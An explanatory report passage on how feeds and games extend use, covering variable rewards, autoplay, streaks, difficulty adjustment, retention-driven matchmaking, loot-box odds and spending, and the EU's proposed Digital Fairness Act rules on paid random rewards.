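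Turner and colleagues built a ratio schedule into their model by assuming that the likes on a post do not depend on how long its author waited before posting. They think this is unlikely to be true on a real platform, where frequent posting may change how many people see each post. So the model's good fit does not show that Twitter rewarded its users on a ratio schedule.

### Short videos

Evidence about watching is thinner. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, published in October 2026, proposes that good videos scattered unpredictably among duller ones help keep people swiping. It also argues that features such as infinite scroll should not count as addictive in isolation, because they probably have more effect on people who are tired, bored or distressed. That would fit Ines after midnight, but the article does not test its theory.

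*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analysed how people watch TikTok. From a video's content, its model could predict with 70 percent accuracy whether a user would watch more than a tenth of it. Much of what people watch is therefore hard for an outsider to predict, although the user may have a better idea of what is coming. When the researchers secretly dropped a few videos from the recommended sequence, users' experience quickly got worse. By contrast, skipping a few spins on a slot machine would not change the player's chances, because each spin is independent.

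Gunschera and colleagues tested whether TikTok makes people want it more than they enjoy it, a pattern central to one leading theory of addiction. In their first experiment, 95 young adults chose whether to exert effort to earn time on TikTok or on Netflix. They were about equally willing to work for either, but liked TikTok less. The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who did not. The first group was no more willing to work for TikTok.

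The researchers also offered TikTok in grey and without sound. People enjoyed this version much less than the normal one, but on average were about as willing to work for it. Addicted people and animals often keep pursuing a reward that has lost its appeal, but the participants who felt addicted did so no more than the others.

These results count against the idea that TikTok creates unusually strong cravings, although the evidence for equal wanting in the first experiment was weak. They do not isolate the effect of unpredictability, because Netflix also recommends programmes that may disappoint. Deciding to work for a block of viewing time is also different from deciding to swipe once more when already in bed with the phone.

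### Near misses

Gambling researchers have long suspected that slot machines keep people playing partly through near misses, losses that look almost like wins, such as two cherries and a lemon. *Vitality structures in ‘addictive’ game design* quotes Skinner as writing that "almost hitting the jack pot" makes a person more likely to play again.

The evidence that near misses keep people gambling is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, found problems in the two experiments most often cited for it. In one, players who had seen near misses on 30 percent of spins kept playing longest after the wins stopped. But the near misses had stopped too, so they could not have been rewarding the extra play. In the other, a near miss came before every win, so it signaled that a win was likely, which near misses on real slot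 machines do not do. Even so, *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still cited the 30 percent result in October 2026.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. In one, 178 students paid 5 cents a play for a one-in-five chance of 40 cents. After 300 plays the wins stopped. Some players then saw near misses instead, while others saw losses that looked less like wins because the first symbol was already wrong. Both groups went on to play a similar number of times, and pigeons in a similar experiment showed no reliable difference either. But a third experiment suggests such tests may miss real effects. Pigeons learned that a signal meant food was coming, but seeing the signal did not make them persist once the food stopped.

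Near misses may change how people feel without changing what they do. In a scratch-card experiment by Stange and Dixon (2020), summarised in FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the rate at which people bought more cards. It is hard to say what would count as a near miss in a feed, since a dull video does not look like a jackpot with one symbol wrong.

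### How far a feed resembles a slot machine

Swiping through a feed does resemble gambling. In both, a person makes a tiny effort, learns the result almost at once and can try again immediately, without knowing whether the next try will be worth it. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* (2025) adds that short videos bring the next possible reward sooner, and that split-screen clips offer two at once, much as newer slot machines let people play several lines on one spin.

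Some designers have sought this effect. Nir Eyal wrote in *Variable Rewards*, a 2012 Nir and Far post for product designers, that such rewards "seem to keep the brain occupied, removing its defenses".

But a gambler stakes money on every spin and may keep playing to win back losses. Ines spends only a few seconds on each swipe, so although she loses sleep over the course of a night, no single dull video leaves her with a loss to recover.

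The odds also arise differently. A slot machine's maker sets them, and the machine draws each result at random, regardless of who is playing. A feed has no fixed odds, and its ranker puts the items it scores highest first. Disappointing items still appear because the predictions are poor, good material runs short or a rule adds variety. A slot machine built on the same principle would pay out as often as it could. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, published in August 2026, concludes that there is no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement a variable-ratio schedule. Showing that they do would require design information that is not public.

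A schedule could still emerge without anyone setting it. Scoring each post separately wouldn't lead software to hold back a good one. Software that learns from return visits or session length might do so if spacing out the best videos kept people watching longer. Pinterest's published method gives no sign of this. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a ranker that receives rewards when an item leads to a deeper session or a new interest, and negative rewards for patterns that predict poor long-term results, such as brief looks with no further engagement. These rewards should push it to remove dull items rather than ration good ones.

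Mbioh (2025), in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, objects more broadly that comparing users to conditioned animals leaves out their reasons for opening the app, which for some people include coping with loneliness or anxiety. A more predictable feed might change little for these people.

The slot-machine comparison suits Ruth better than Ines. Ruth pays for each random draw, and the company sets the odds.

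### Separating unpredictability from good content

A change to a feed can make it both better and less predictable, so longer sessions do not show that unpredictability keeps people watching. Suppose a new ranker raises the share of videos that Ines loves from 10 to 50 percent, and she watches for longer. The videos are better, but it is also harder to predict whether she will love the next one (the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25). Raising the share again, to 90 percent, would separate the two explanations, because the videos would improve while the variance fell. If she watched even longer, better content would be the more likely cause. If she watched less, unpredictability might have been keeping her watching, although she might also have left satisfied.

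A company could get a clearer answer from an A/B test that keeps the quality of the videos the same. One group would get the videos they would probably like most at random points. A second group would get them as every tenth video, with a counter showing how many swipes remained until the next. Because a counter might prompt people to stop, the random group would need one too, but theirs would show only how many videos they had watched. If the random group still watched for longer, better content could not explain the difference.

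Shen and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect that result. Picking the favourites in advance would be hard, since a "favourite" that disappointed would make the second group's feed unpredictable too. Extra viewing alone would not show that the random feed was addictive, because people also keep reading a detective novel to find out who did it. The company would need to ask both groups the next morning whether they wished they had stopped sooner.

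## How feeds and games pace a session and bring people back

A counter in a feed would regularly remind viewers that they could stop. Designers can add or remove such moments, and they can give people reasons to return. Both affect how much people use a product, even if its videos or levels stay the same.

### A session as a series of chances to stop

If a user has the same probability, h, of quitting after each item, the average session lasts 1/h items, so halving h doubles its length. For example, cutting the chance of quitting after each video from 10 percent to 5 percent raises the average session from ten videos to twenty.

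Ines watches about 360 videos a night, so h, her chance of quitting after each video, is about 0.28 percent. When h is that small, a slight drop in it adds many videos. A feature that lowered everyone's chance of quitting by 0.1 percentage points would take a user who watches ten videos to 10.1. It would take Ines from 360 to about 560, keeping her up for another hour and forty minutes. This is one way the average gain in an A/B test could come mostly from the people who already watch the most.

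h changes during a session. It rises when a bus arrives or a viewer's eyes start to close, and it jumps at stopping points. Suppose a site shows ten posts per page. Readers have a 1 percent chance of quitting after each post, and a fifth of those who reach the bottom of a page also stop there. They read about 35 posts on average. If the site removes the page breaks by switching to infinite scroll, the average rises to 100 with posts of the same quality.

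Autoplay continues a session unless the user stops it, and many users dislike this. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 people in the United States and found that autoplay and recommendations were the main things that made them feel less in control, while search and playlists helped them feel more in control. For *Don’t Let Netflix Drive the Bus*, Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular Netflix users, who described features that encouraged them to watch more than they had planned.

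In a four-day study of 30 students, *WatchLens* (2026) compared two ways of choosing the videos suggested beside the current one. Students returned to the main feed more often when the suggestions were more varied than when they closely resembled the current video, but left the platform at about the same rate in both cases. A design can therefore interrupt a run of suggested videos without ending the session.

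### Switching off autoplay on Netflix

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports an experiment with 76 adults in the United States who watched Netflix at least three times a week. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to switch off autoplay, which starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes, so that they had to press a button to continue. The other half left it on. After 10 to 17 days, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who compared the study period with the previous six months.

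People without autoplay watched 21 minutes less per day than the other group, in sessions about 17 minutes shorter. These are large differences, since participants had previously averaged about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of 56 minutes. In the stopping model, sessions would shorten by about 17 minutes if the chance of quitting after each episode rose by nearly half. The gap between episodes grew by only 24 seconds, and the time between sessions did not change detectably.

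Both groups watched more per day than before the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix. The 21 minutes are therefore a smaller increase in the group without autoplay, not a drop in its daily viewing. That group's sessions did become shorter than they had been.

Some of the difference may come from episodes that played while participants were asleep. Several used Netflix to fall asleep, and autoplay keeps playing episodes and recording them as watched. The study was also small and short, and it excluded light users and anyone who had previously turned autoplay off.

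It is less clear that the extra viewing was unwanted. Before the experiment, 95 percent of participants said they felt in control of their time on Netflix, although 62 percent disagreed that they liked content to play automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had switched autoplay off planned to turn it back on, often because they did not want to reach for the remote. About a third planned to leave it off. One participant had started counting episodes because each now required a button press. Lead author Brennan Schaffner told UChicago News (*UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*) that five seconds is hardly enough time for viewers to revisit their original intentions.

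### Reasons to come back

A person's total use is the number of sessions multiplied by their average length. Autoplay affects session length. Other tools increase the number of sessions, some by penalizing people for staying away.

One way to tell whether a tool punishes staying away or rewards coming back is to compare what a user has before and after a week away. It punishes if the user has lost something, and rewards if they have only missed a chance to gain something.

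| Tool | How it works | After a week away |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A message prompts the user to open the app | Nothing lost |
| Disappearing story | A friend's post vanishes, usually after 24 hours | Missed some posts |
| Daily quest | The game gives a small reward for a task that changes each day | Missed seven rewards |
| Energy timer | Playing uses up lives or energy, which refill slowly up to a limit | Has a full stock, but no more than that |
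| Limited-time event | The game offers special levels or items for a few days | Missed the items, and may lose progress towards them |
| Streak | A counter shows how many days in a row the user has taken part | Lost the whole count |
| Battle pass | The player earns a series of rewards by playing during a season, often after paying to take part | Has less time to earn rewards already paid for |

Some notifications are prompted by another person, such as a friend sending a message. The company prompts others, such as "see what you've missed", to advertise the app, and it can choose when to send them. If Ines usually opens her app at 11:40 p.m., a notification at 11:30 will probably get her to open it. That timing would do well in an A/B test that counts sessions, even though she regrets the hours that follow.

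Streaks penalize absence most directly, and the penalty grows with the length of the streak. A new user who misses a day loses almost nothing, but someone who has kept a streak for 200 days loses all 200. That person may open the app for a minute just to save the streak, which raises retention but isn't evidence that they enjoyed the app.

A battle pass puts the most pressure on players near its end. Suppose a $10 pass offers 100 rewards over 70 days. A player who has earned one a day for 60 days then needs to earn four a day to collect the rest. The remaining 40 would be easier to ignore if the player had not paid.

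Energy timers end a session and schedule the next one. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) describes a puzzle game similar to Candy Crush in which players start with five lives and lose one each time they fail a level. The game restores one life every 30 minutes, up to five, so a player who has run out has a full set after two and a half hours and gains nothing more by waiting longer. Players can also buy a life to keep playing.

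A missed reward can feel like a punishment, as when someone misses an event that all their friends attended. *Exploratory study of Addicting Design* (Sinders and Gad el Rab, 2026) includes this fear of missing out in a list of 19 features that may facilitate addiction, along with notifications and endless scrolling. Sinders and Gad el Rab argue that such features become addictive in combination, and that several, such as tools for finding friends, can be good for users. They compiled the list from earlier papers and did not measure how much each feature changes people's use.

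Callum's friends meet online at eight to play, and if he skips a week he may fall behind them. A weekly reward that players can earn only as a group would strengthen his sense of obligation, even though no designer had to create it. Daily tasks can also make a game more varied. EA's *Apex Legends Matchmaking Update* says that daily and weekly challenges may encourage players of its shooting game to try unfamiliar characters and weapons.

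### Between boredom and frustration

A game's difficulty strongly affects whether people keep playing within a session. In *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames*, Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga (2020) describe the usual aim as keeping the player neither bored nor overwhelmed. Designers have long done this by hand, for instance by putting an easy level after a hard one. But a hard level can still be fun. Jan Wedekind of King, which makes Candy Crush Saga, urged designers to treat difficulty and fun separately, according to mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a ‘good’ Candy Crush Saga level*.

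In the game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, players were 14 percent more likely to take a break of at least ten minutes after failing a level than after clearing one for the first time. Harder levels brought in more money because players paid for help, but more players gave up on them for good.

Dynamic difficulty adjustment automatically changes a game's difficulty for each player. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017) describes a version from Electronic Arts, the publisher of FIFA and Apex Legends. This version represents a player's progress as a network of states, with a probability of moving from one state to another. The software adjusts these probabilities to keep the player in the game for as long as possible.

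In a hypothetical game, a player who has failed a level four times has a 12 percent chance of quitting after another failure but only a 2 percent chance after a win. If the player wins a quarter of the time, the chance of quitting after the next attempt is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 12 = 9.5 percent. If the software makes the level easy enough to win three-quarters of the time, that chance drops to 4.5 percent. Making every level this easy could backfire, because players might get bored or run out of levels.

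EA used its system in several games, and engagement rose by 9 percent in the best case, with no effect on revenue.

Ascarza and colleagues report a field experiment with about 330,000 players who had passed level 20 and then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week. For a randomly chosen 42 percent, the software made the boards easier by placing more pieces of the same colour together. It reset the difficulty every midnight, and the less someone had played in the past week, the easier their boards became.

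On the first day, players with easier boards won about 51 percent of rounds, compared with 37 percent for the comparison group. Their chance of starting another round within ten minutes, if they had lives left, rose from 81.8 to 83.9 percent. In the stopping model, that change lengthens a run of play from 5.5 rounds to 6.2. The actual increase was larger, from 5.6 to 6.8 rounds that day, probably in part because players who win keep their lives. Over the following month, the players with easier boards played about 20 percent more than the comparison group.

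Players given easier boards also spent more, which the company had not expected. They were less likely to use paid help in any one round. But every 20 levels from level 40, the game had "gates" where players had to wait five days or pay about a dollar, and these players were more likely to pay. The company could therefore make the game both more pleasant and more profitable. King's designers reason similarly. One compared players saved from quitting to "compound interest", because they may start spending at later levels.

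Players have long suspected EA of adjusting difficulty to sell more loot boxes. OECD's *EA Sued Over AI-Driven Dynamic Difficulty to Boost Loot Box Sales* (2020) summarises a class action alleging that the company did this secretly. The plaintiffs dropped the case on 11 February 2021, according to PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*. EA says in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that it gave the plaintiffs technical details and access to its engineers. It owns a patent on the technology but says it has never used it in FIFA, Madden or NHL. In an earlier statement, reported in GamesRadar's *EA releases statement refuting claims of dynamic difficulty in FIFA 19*, EA described the technology's aim as helping players who are stuck. These denials don't contradict the 2017 results, which came from other EA games.

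### Choosing opponents who keep people playing

When two people play each other, the difficulty of the game depends on the opponent. Most matchmaking software looks for players of similar skill. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) instead proposed pairing people to keep as many of them playing as possible. Several of the researchers worked at EA, and they used records of 36.9 million one-on-one matches from an EA game.

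Their system works in four steps:

1. It estimates each player's skill from past results and predicts how likely each possible opponent is to win, lose or draw.
2. A statistical model predicts how likely each player is to stop playing for at least eight hours after each of those outcomes. Its inputs include the results, timing and goal difference of the player's last ten matches, and how often the player has played recently.
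3. For every possible pair, the software adds up the two players' expected risks of stopping.
4. A standard algorithm finds the set of pairs with the lowest total risk, using every waiting player once.

Recent results matter a great deal. The researchers also counted how many players stopped for a week after different sequences of results:

| Previous two matches | Stopped after then winning | Stopped after then losing |
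|---|---|---|
| Two losses | about 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Two wins | 3.7% | 4.9% |

A win does more to keep a player who has just lost twice than one who has just won twice. Suppose four people are waiting for a match, two strong players who have each just lost twice and two weaker players who have each just won twice. A strong player beats a weaker one nine times out of ten, and there are no draws. Skill-based matching pairs players of equal skill, so everyone has an even chance of winning. Matching for engagement instead pairs each strong player with a weaker one, which lowers the average risk that a player stops playing from 4.1 to about 3.9 percent.

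The strong players' risk falls from 3.9 to 2.9 percent, but the weaker players' risk rises from 4.3 to 4.8 percent. The weaker players face a nine-in-ten chance of defeat because someone else needs a win. Because the system minimises total risk, it can give one player a worse experience to keep another in the game.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation. In pools of 200 to 500 people, it kept an average of 0.7 percent more players per round than skill-based matching. In pools of 100, skill-based matching did better by 1.2 percent. The researchers calculated that a 0.7 percent advantage would compound to 15 percent over 20 rounds if it stayed the same each round. The simulation used the same model to pair players and to determine who quit, so the gains depend on that model being right. The researchers noted that a company could change the objective to time played or money spent.

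Later evidence is mixed. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) describes an analysis of 5.4 million online chess matches that estimated a gain of 4 to 6 percent from a similar approach. But in early 2024, Activision tested looser skill matching on half of its North American Call of Duty players. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) reports that fewer players returned within two weeks in every group except the most skilled tenth. This suggests that, in Call of Duty at least, fair matches and retention mostly go together. The test doesn't refute the EA proposal, because Activision loosened its rules without choosing each opponent to prevent quitting.

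EA says that Apex Legends does not use this kind of matchmaking. Its team wrote that "we never build an algorithm that is directly optimizing for retention" and that persuading someone to play an extra hour a day would be good for neither side. But the team also said it was unlikely to adopt a matchmaking change worldwide unless long-term retention improved. Retention therefore influences which version the team keeps, even though the software never calculates it when choosing an opponent. Its influence is weaker than in the 2017 proposal, because every version still tries to make fair matches.

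EA also judges changes by how well players are matched and how long they wait. EA's *Matchmaking Tests Update* (2026) describes a regional test in which the software searched for well-matched players for 60 seconds instead of 30 before widening its criteria. The longer search reduced mismatches without making waits much longer, and EA adopted it worldwide in May 2026.

### Cliffhangers and personal pacing

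Designers can reply that all this is ordinary craft. Victorian novelists ended their instalments at moments of danger, and television writers end episodes the same way. A level that nobody can pass is a bad level. The Apex Legends team similarly says that nobody can measure fun directly, so whether players keep coming back over weeks is one of the few reliable signs of it.

In the Netflix experiment, both groups could watch the same series with the same cliffhangers, but people who had to press a button to continue stopped sooner. Good writing can explain why someone wants the next episode, but it can't explain this difference, so the experiment helps separate the effect of the writing from the effect of how a company delivers it.

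Personalisation is a bigger departure from the novel, which ends the same way for every reader. A good tutor also adjusts the difficulty for each pupil, and few people would object, but a tutor can ask why a pupil has stopped coming. The puzzle game's software made the boards easier for anyone who had been playing less. Some of those players had probably got stuck, and the change helped them. Others may have decided to spend their evenings differently, and log data does not show which players had which reason.

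Suppose Ruth's game used the same system and she decided to cut down. After a quiet week, she would find the levels unusually easy without knowing why. The experiment suggests that she would play more and be more likely to return the next day. In the experiment, easier boards also raised spending, most of all among people who had already spent money on the game. The system would make it harder for Ruth to cut down, even though no one at the company knew she had decided to.

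Continuous testing makes feeds and games even more different from older media. A novelist learns slowly, from sales and letters, how readers in general respond. Activision can change the rules for half of its players in a region and see within weeks who comes back. Such tests can protect players, as when Activision kept the matching rules that helped all but its most skilled players. But a test that counts only return visits can't show whether players are glad they came back.

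### Putting friction back

If removing stopping points makes sessions longer, adding them should make sessions shorter. The Netflix result supports this, since a single button press made a difference. Some phone apps go further and make the user wait several seconds before opening a chosen app, then ask whether they still want to open it.

A delay before the app opens suits people who reach for the phone out of habit, because it interrupts the automatic response. Ines would see it only once a night, before the first of her 360 videos, so a prompt every half-hour might suit her better. If she had a one-in-five chance of stopping at each prompt, her average session would fall to about 170 videos, or just under an hour and a half. The benefit would be smaller if she learned to dismiss the prompt without thinking, which she might.

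Games already interrupt play, but they often sell a way around the interruption. Players in the puzzle game were more likely to take a break after clearing the last level before a gate than after other levels, even though they had lives left and could have replayed old levels. More of them also quit for good at that point, but the gates brought in money. A five-day wait might be the game's most useful feature for someone who wanted to play less, but players could skip it for a dollar.

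## Paid random rewards and the people who spend most on them

A player who pays a dollar to skip a five-day wait knows what the dollar will buy, but someone who buys a loot box knows at most the odds of getting each item. An unlucky player can pay several times the average price for the same item, and paying through a virtual currency makes it hard to track how much they have spent.

### From money to prize

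The word gacha comes from Japanese vending machines that dispense a random toy in a capsule. In a game, the purchase usually takes several steps:

1. The player buys a virtual currency, such as gems, in bundles. Larger bundles give more gems per dollar.
2. The player exchanges gems for a draw, sometimes by way of a second currency such as tickets.
3. The game's server picks a prize at random from a list in which the best items have the lowest probabilities.
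4. If the player already owns the prize, the game often converts the duplicate into a small upgrade.
5. In many games, a counter records how many draws in a row have missed the top prize. When it reaches a set number, the next draw always wins. Players call this a "pity" rule.

Suppose a game sells 500 gems for $5 or 6,000 for $50, and a draw costs 240 gems. A draw then costs $2.40 with the small bundle and $2 with the large one. The small bundle is enough for two draws and leaves 20 gems, which are useless unless the player buys more.

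### What one item costs

Suppose Ruth wants an item and has a 1 percent chance of winning it on each $2 draw. Without a pity rule, each draw is independent, like Ines's swipes. Ruth needs 100 draws on average, which cost $200, and her chance of still not having the item after n draws is 0.99ⁿ. The table compares this with a game whose pity rule guarantees the item on the hundredth draw.

| | No pity rule | Guarantee on draw 100 |
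|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $200 | $127 |
| Half of players pay no more than | $138 | $138 |
| One player in 20 pays at least | $598 | $200 |
| One player in 100 pays at least | $918 | $200 |

The rule doesn't change what lucky players pay, but it prevents very large bills. About 37 percent of players would reach the hundredth draw and pay the maximum of $200.

The guarantee also makes it harder to stop. After 80 failures without a pity rule, Ruth would still need another $200 on average, so she would have no more reason to continue than at the start. With the rule, she would need about $36 on average and $40 at most. If the item is available only this week and the counter then resets, stopping would waste the $160 she has already spent, which creates the same pressure as the last days of a battle pass.

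Ruth's $400 a month buys 200 draws. In the game without a pity rule, she has a 13 percent chance of going a whole month without winning the item.

*Genshin Impact*, a role-playing game from HoYoverse, is a well-known real example. Its published rules give a base chance of 0.6 percent for a top-tier character, a guarantee within 90 draws, and an overall rate of 1.6 percent including the guarantee. If the chance stayed at 0.6 percent until the ninetieth draw, the average wait would be about 70 draws, or a rate of only 1.4 percent. The chance must therefore rise before then, and players who pooled their results found that it climbs steeply from about the seventy-fourth draw.

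Under the game's original rules, the first top-tier character a player drew also had only a 50 percent chance of being the advertised one. If it wasn't, the next top-tier character was guaranteed to be. Getting the advertised character therefore took about 94 draws on average and 180 at most. At roughly $2 a draw, the price in the largest bundle, that would cost about $190 on average and $360 at most, though players also earn some draws by playing.

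Collecting a full set costs even more. If every draw gives one of ten equally likely items, the first new item takes one draw, the last takes ten on average, and the whole set takes about 29. In 2012 Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency declared it illegal to offer a special prize for completing such a set, a practice known as "complete gacha".

### Who pays

*Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close, Spicer and colleagues, 2021) pooled earlier surveys of 7,767 loot box buyers. The top 5 percent each spent more than $100 a month and together accounted for about half of all spending. Nearly a third of this group scored in the range for problem gambling. Spending rose with gambling scores but not with income, which is evidence against the idea that the biggest spenders are mostly people with money to spare.

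If 5 percent of buyers supply half the money, the average buyer in that group spends 19 times as much as the average buyer outside it. Ruth, who spends $400 a month, is well inside the top group. If the problem gamblers in that group spend as much on average as its other members, they bring in about a sixth of the revenue. These figures come from volunteers who estimated their own spending. Purchase records would be more accurate, but companies rarely share them.

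The industry replies that most players spend little or nothing. Ilkka Paananen, chief executive of the Finnish studio Supercell, says that around 95 percent of its monthly players play for free, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026). That is compatible with the survey results, because a small number of people who pay a great deal can keep a game free for nearly everyone else. The 95 percent figure does not show whether those people can afford what they spend.

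### The link with problem gambling

In the best-known early study, *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (2018), David Zendle and Paul Cairns surveyed 7,422 gamers. Participants completed the Problem Gambling Severity Index, nine questions about the past year, such as whether they had bet more than they could afford to lose. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 8 or more indicates problem gambling. People with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes, and severity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in spending. The link with other in-game purchases was weaker, so the result probably does not just reflect gamblers spending more on everything.

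Other surveys have found much the same. In a 2021 meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, Garea, Drummond and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between loot-box spending and problem gambling. Spicer, Nicklin and colleagues (2022) found 0.27. Both are small to moderate correlations. Either measure accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the other (the correlation squared), so a company could not reliably identify problem gamblers from their spending. Some of the overlap may also be artificial, if respondents counted loot boxes as gambling when answering the questions.

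A correlation between buying loot boxes and gambling cannot show which came first. Loot boxes may lead people to gamble, or people who already gamble may buy more loot boxes, as the industry suggests. Impulsive people may also do more of both. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes the first view in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), calling paid loot boxes and pay-to-win purchases "a gateway from gaming to gambling".

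The best evidence that loot boxes lead people to gamble comes from *The gamblers of the future?* (2023), in which Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark followed young adults for six months. Among the 415 who did not gamble at the start, those who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have begun gambling by the end. Spending on items with known contents did not predict this. But the study did not assign loot boxes at random, and people drawn to games of chance might try loot boxes first simply because loot boxes are already on their phones.

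There is also some evidence that random rewards get more money out of people who already have gambling problems. Zendle (2019) compared what 112 players of *Heroes of the Storm* said they had spent before and after the game stopped selling loot boxes. Problem gamblers cut their spending significantly more than other players. The study was small and had no comparison game, but its result is hard to explain if loot boxes were just one of many things these players happened to spend money on.

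The industry's explanation is therefore a better answer to the gateway claim than to the complaint about who pays. If gamblers simply buy more boxes, banning the boxes might not prevent any new cases of problem gambling. But without a ban, games would still earn a disproportionate share of their money from people who already struggle to control such spending. Ruth may have a gambling score of zero and a good salary, so neither explanation settles her case.

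### Bans, a settlement and age ratings

Belgium has one of the strictest rules on loot boxes. Its law defines gambling broadly enough to include a paid game of chance whose prizes cannot be sold for money. In April 2018 its Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes in several popular games were illegal without a gambling licence. Electronic Arts stopped selling the currency for FIFA's card packs there in early 2019, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games.

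Many other companies kept selling random rewards in Belgium despite the ban. For *Breaking Ban* (2023), Leon Xiao checked the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in 2022 and found that 82 still made money this way, so a parent there could not assume that a popular game had no loot boxes. The regulator had done little to enforce the ban, which mainly hurt the companies that obeyed it. Xiao did not measure spending, and Belgians may still have spent less than they would have without the ban.

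The Dutch gambling authority sought to fine Electronic Arts up to €10 million over FIFA packs, but the country's highest administrative court sided with the company in March 2022. The court treated the packs as part of a larger game of skill rather than as a separate game of chance.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission relied on consumer protection law instead. It accused HoYoverse of misleading players, including children, about the odds and real cost of prizes in *Genshin Impact*, and of breaking children's privacy rules. In January 2025 HoYoverse agreed to pay $20 million while disputing many of the allegations. It also agreed to block purchases by under-16s unless a parent consents, to publish its odds and exchange rates, and to let players buy loot boxes directly with real money. The settlement binds only HoYoverse and doesn't limit how much adults can spend.

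Publishing the odds for loot boxes helps only if players see them. China has required games to publish these odds since 2017. In *Gaming the system* (2021), Xiao and colleagues examined the highest-grossing iPhone games there. Almost all of those with loot boxes published the odds, but only about one in twenty displayed them prominently.

PEGI, the age-rating system used in most of Europe, has given games that sell paid random items a rating of at least 16 since June 2026, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026). As a result, *EA Sports FC*, the successor to FIFA, went from PEGI 3 to PEGI 16. The rating informs parents about a game's contents, but the game can still sell these items.

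### Articles 14 to 16 of the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would regulate the sale of paid random rewards. Three of its articles deal with spending in games. The Commission published the final proposal on 11 November 2026. Some reports describe a draft that leaked shortly before then, which largely matches the final version, according to Mobilegamer.biz.

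| Article | All players | Players under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 14: virtual currencies | The game shows what each item costs in real money | Paid currency is off until a parent approves it |
| 15: paid random rewards | The game shows the odds and offers an off switch | Ban |
| 16: pay-to-win and pay-to-progress | No special rule | Ban |

The stricter rules would apply when a game is directed at minors or when the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that a player is under 18. Breaking any of the three articles would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), so a regulator would not have to prove separately that the practice distorted anyone's choices. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. That power depends on a separate reform of enforcement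 (Benton, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, 2026).

Article 14 deals with the bundle problem. Petrov reports that the game would have to work out a price for any item without a direct one, leaving out bulk bonuses and promotions. In the earlier example, the price of a draw would be $2.40 even for someone who had bought the larger bundle.

Article 15 covers loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs under the name "paid-for variable reward systems". Petrov describes a duty to show which types of item a player can win and the odds of each type. Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies* (2026), which covers the leaked draft, mentions the odds of each individual item. The difference would matter to Ruth, because if there are ten equally likely "legendary" items, a 1 percent chance of getting a legendary is only a 0.1 percent chance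 of getting the one she wants.

The off switch would be the main new protection for adults. Few people are likely to use it without prompting, as with Meta's option to hide like counts. It could still help Ruth if she had already decided to stop, but much less if she could turn the draws back on in seconds. Article 17 would require a similar switch for features that encourage compulsive use. Evans (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes*, also mentions spending limits, which other accounts of the proposal leave out.

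Article 16 bans selling minors a competitive advantage or a way past an artificial difficulty barrier. The puzzle game's paid gates look like a clear case, but a very hard level is less clear, since all difficulty is artificial in the sense that designers create it. A regulator might need internal test results to learn whether the company made a level harder in order to sell help.

### The industry's objections

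Two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" in a joint statement. They said it would undermine protections that already work, such as PEGI ratings, parental controls and spending tools (quoted in Mobilegamer.biz, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*, 2026).

The trade bodies' most specific complaint is about which games count as directed at minors. The proposal lets regulators use age ratings as evidence, along with marketing and account data. The trade bodies say that in practice this would cover every game rated below PEGI 18. The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that a rating shows whom a game is suitable for, not who plays it. A crossword app may be suitable for a seven-year-old and have hardly any players under 40.

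Petrov notes that games selling random items now get a PEGI 16 rating, which on the industry's reading would bar them from selling those items. A publisher would in practice need a PEGI 18 rating to keep its loot boxes. Ruth could lose her draws even though Article 15 lets adults buy them, because the makers of a gentle puzzle game might drop the draws rather than carry an adults-only label. The industry's reading may be too broad, since a rating is only one kind of evidence. The leaked draft treated minors as a significant part of a game's audience if they made up at least 25 percent of it, but Petrov's account of the final text does not mention that threshold.

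Paananen objects to the price rule because players buy currency at different prices, so "any euro figure is a guess". This is true of what a particular player paid. But a price calculated without discounts would generally be too high rather than too low, and a player who sees $2.40 for a draw that cost $2 is better informed than one who sees 240 gems.

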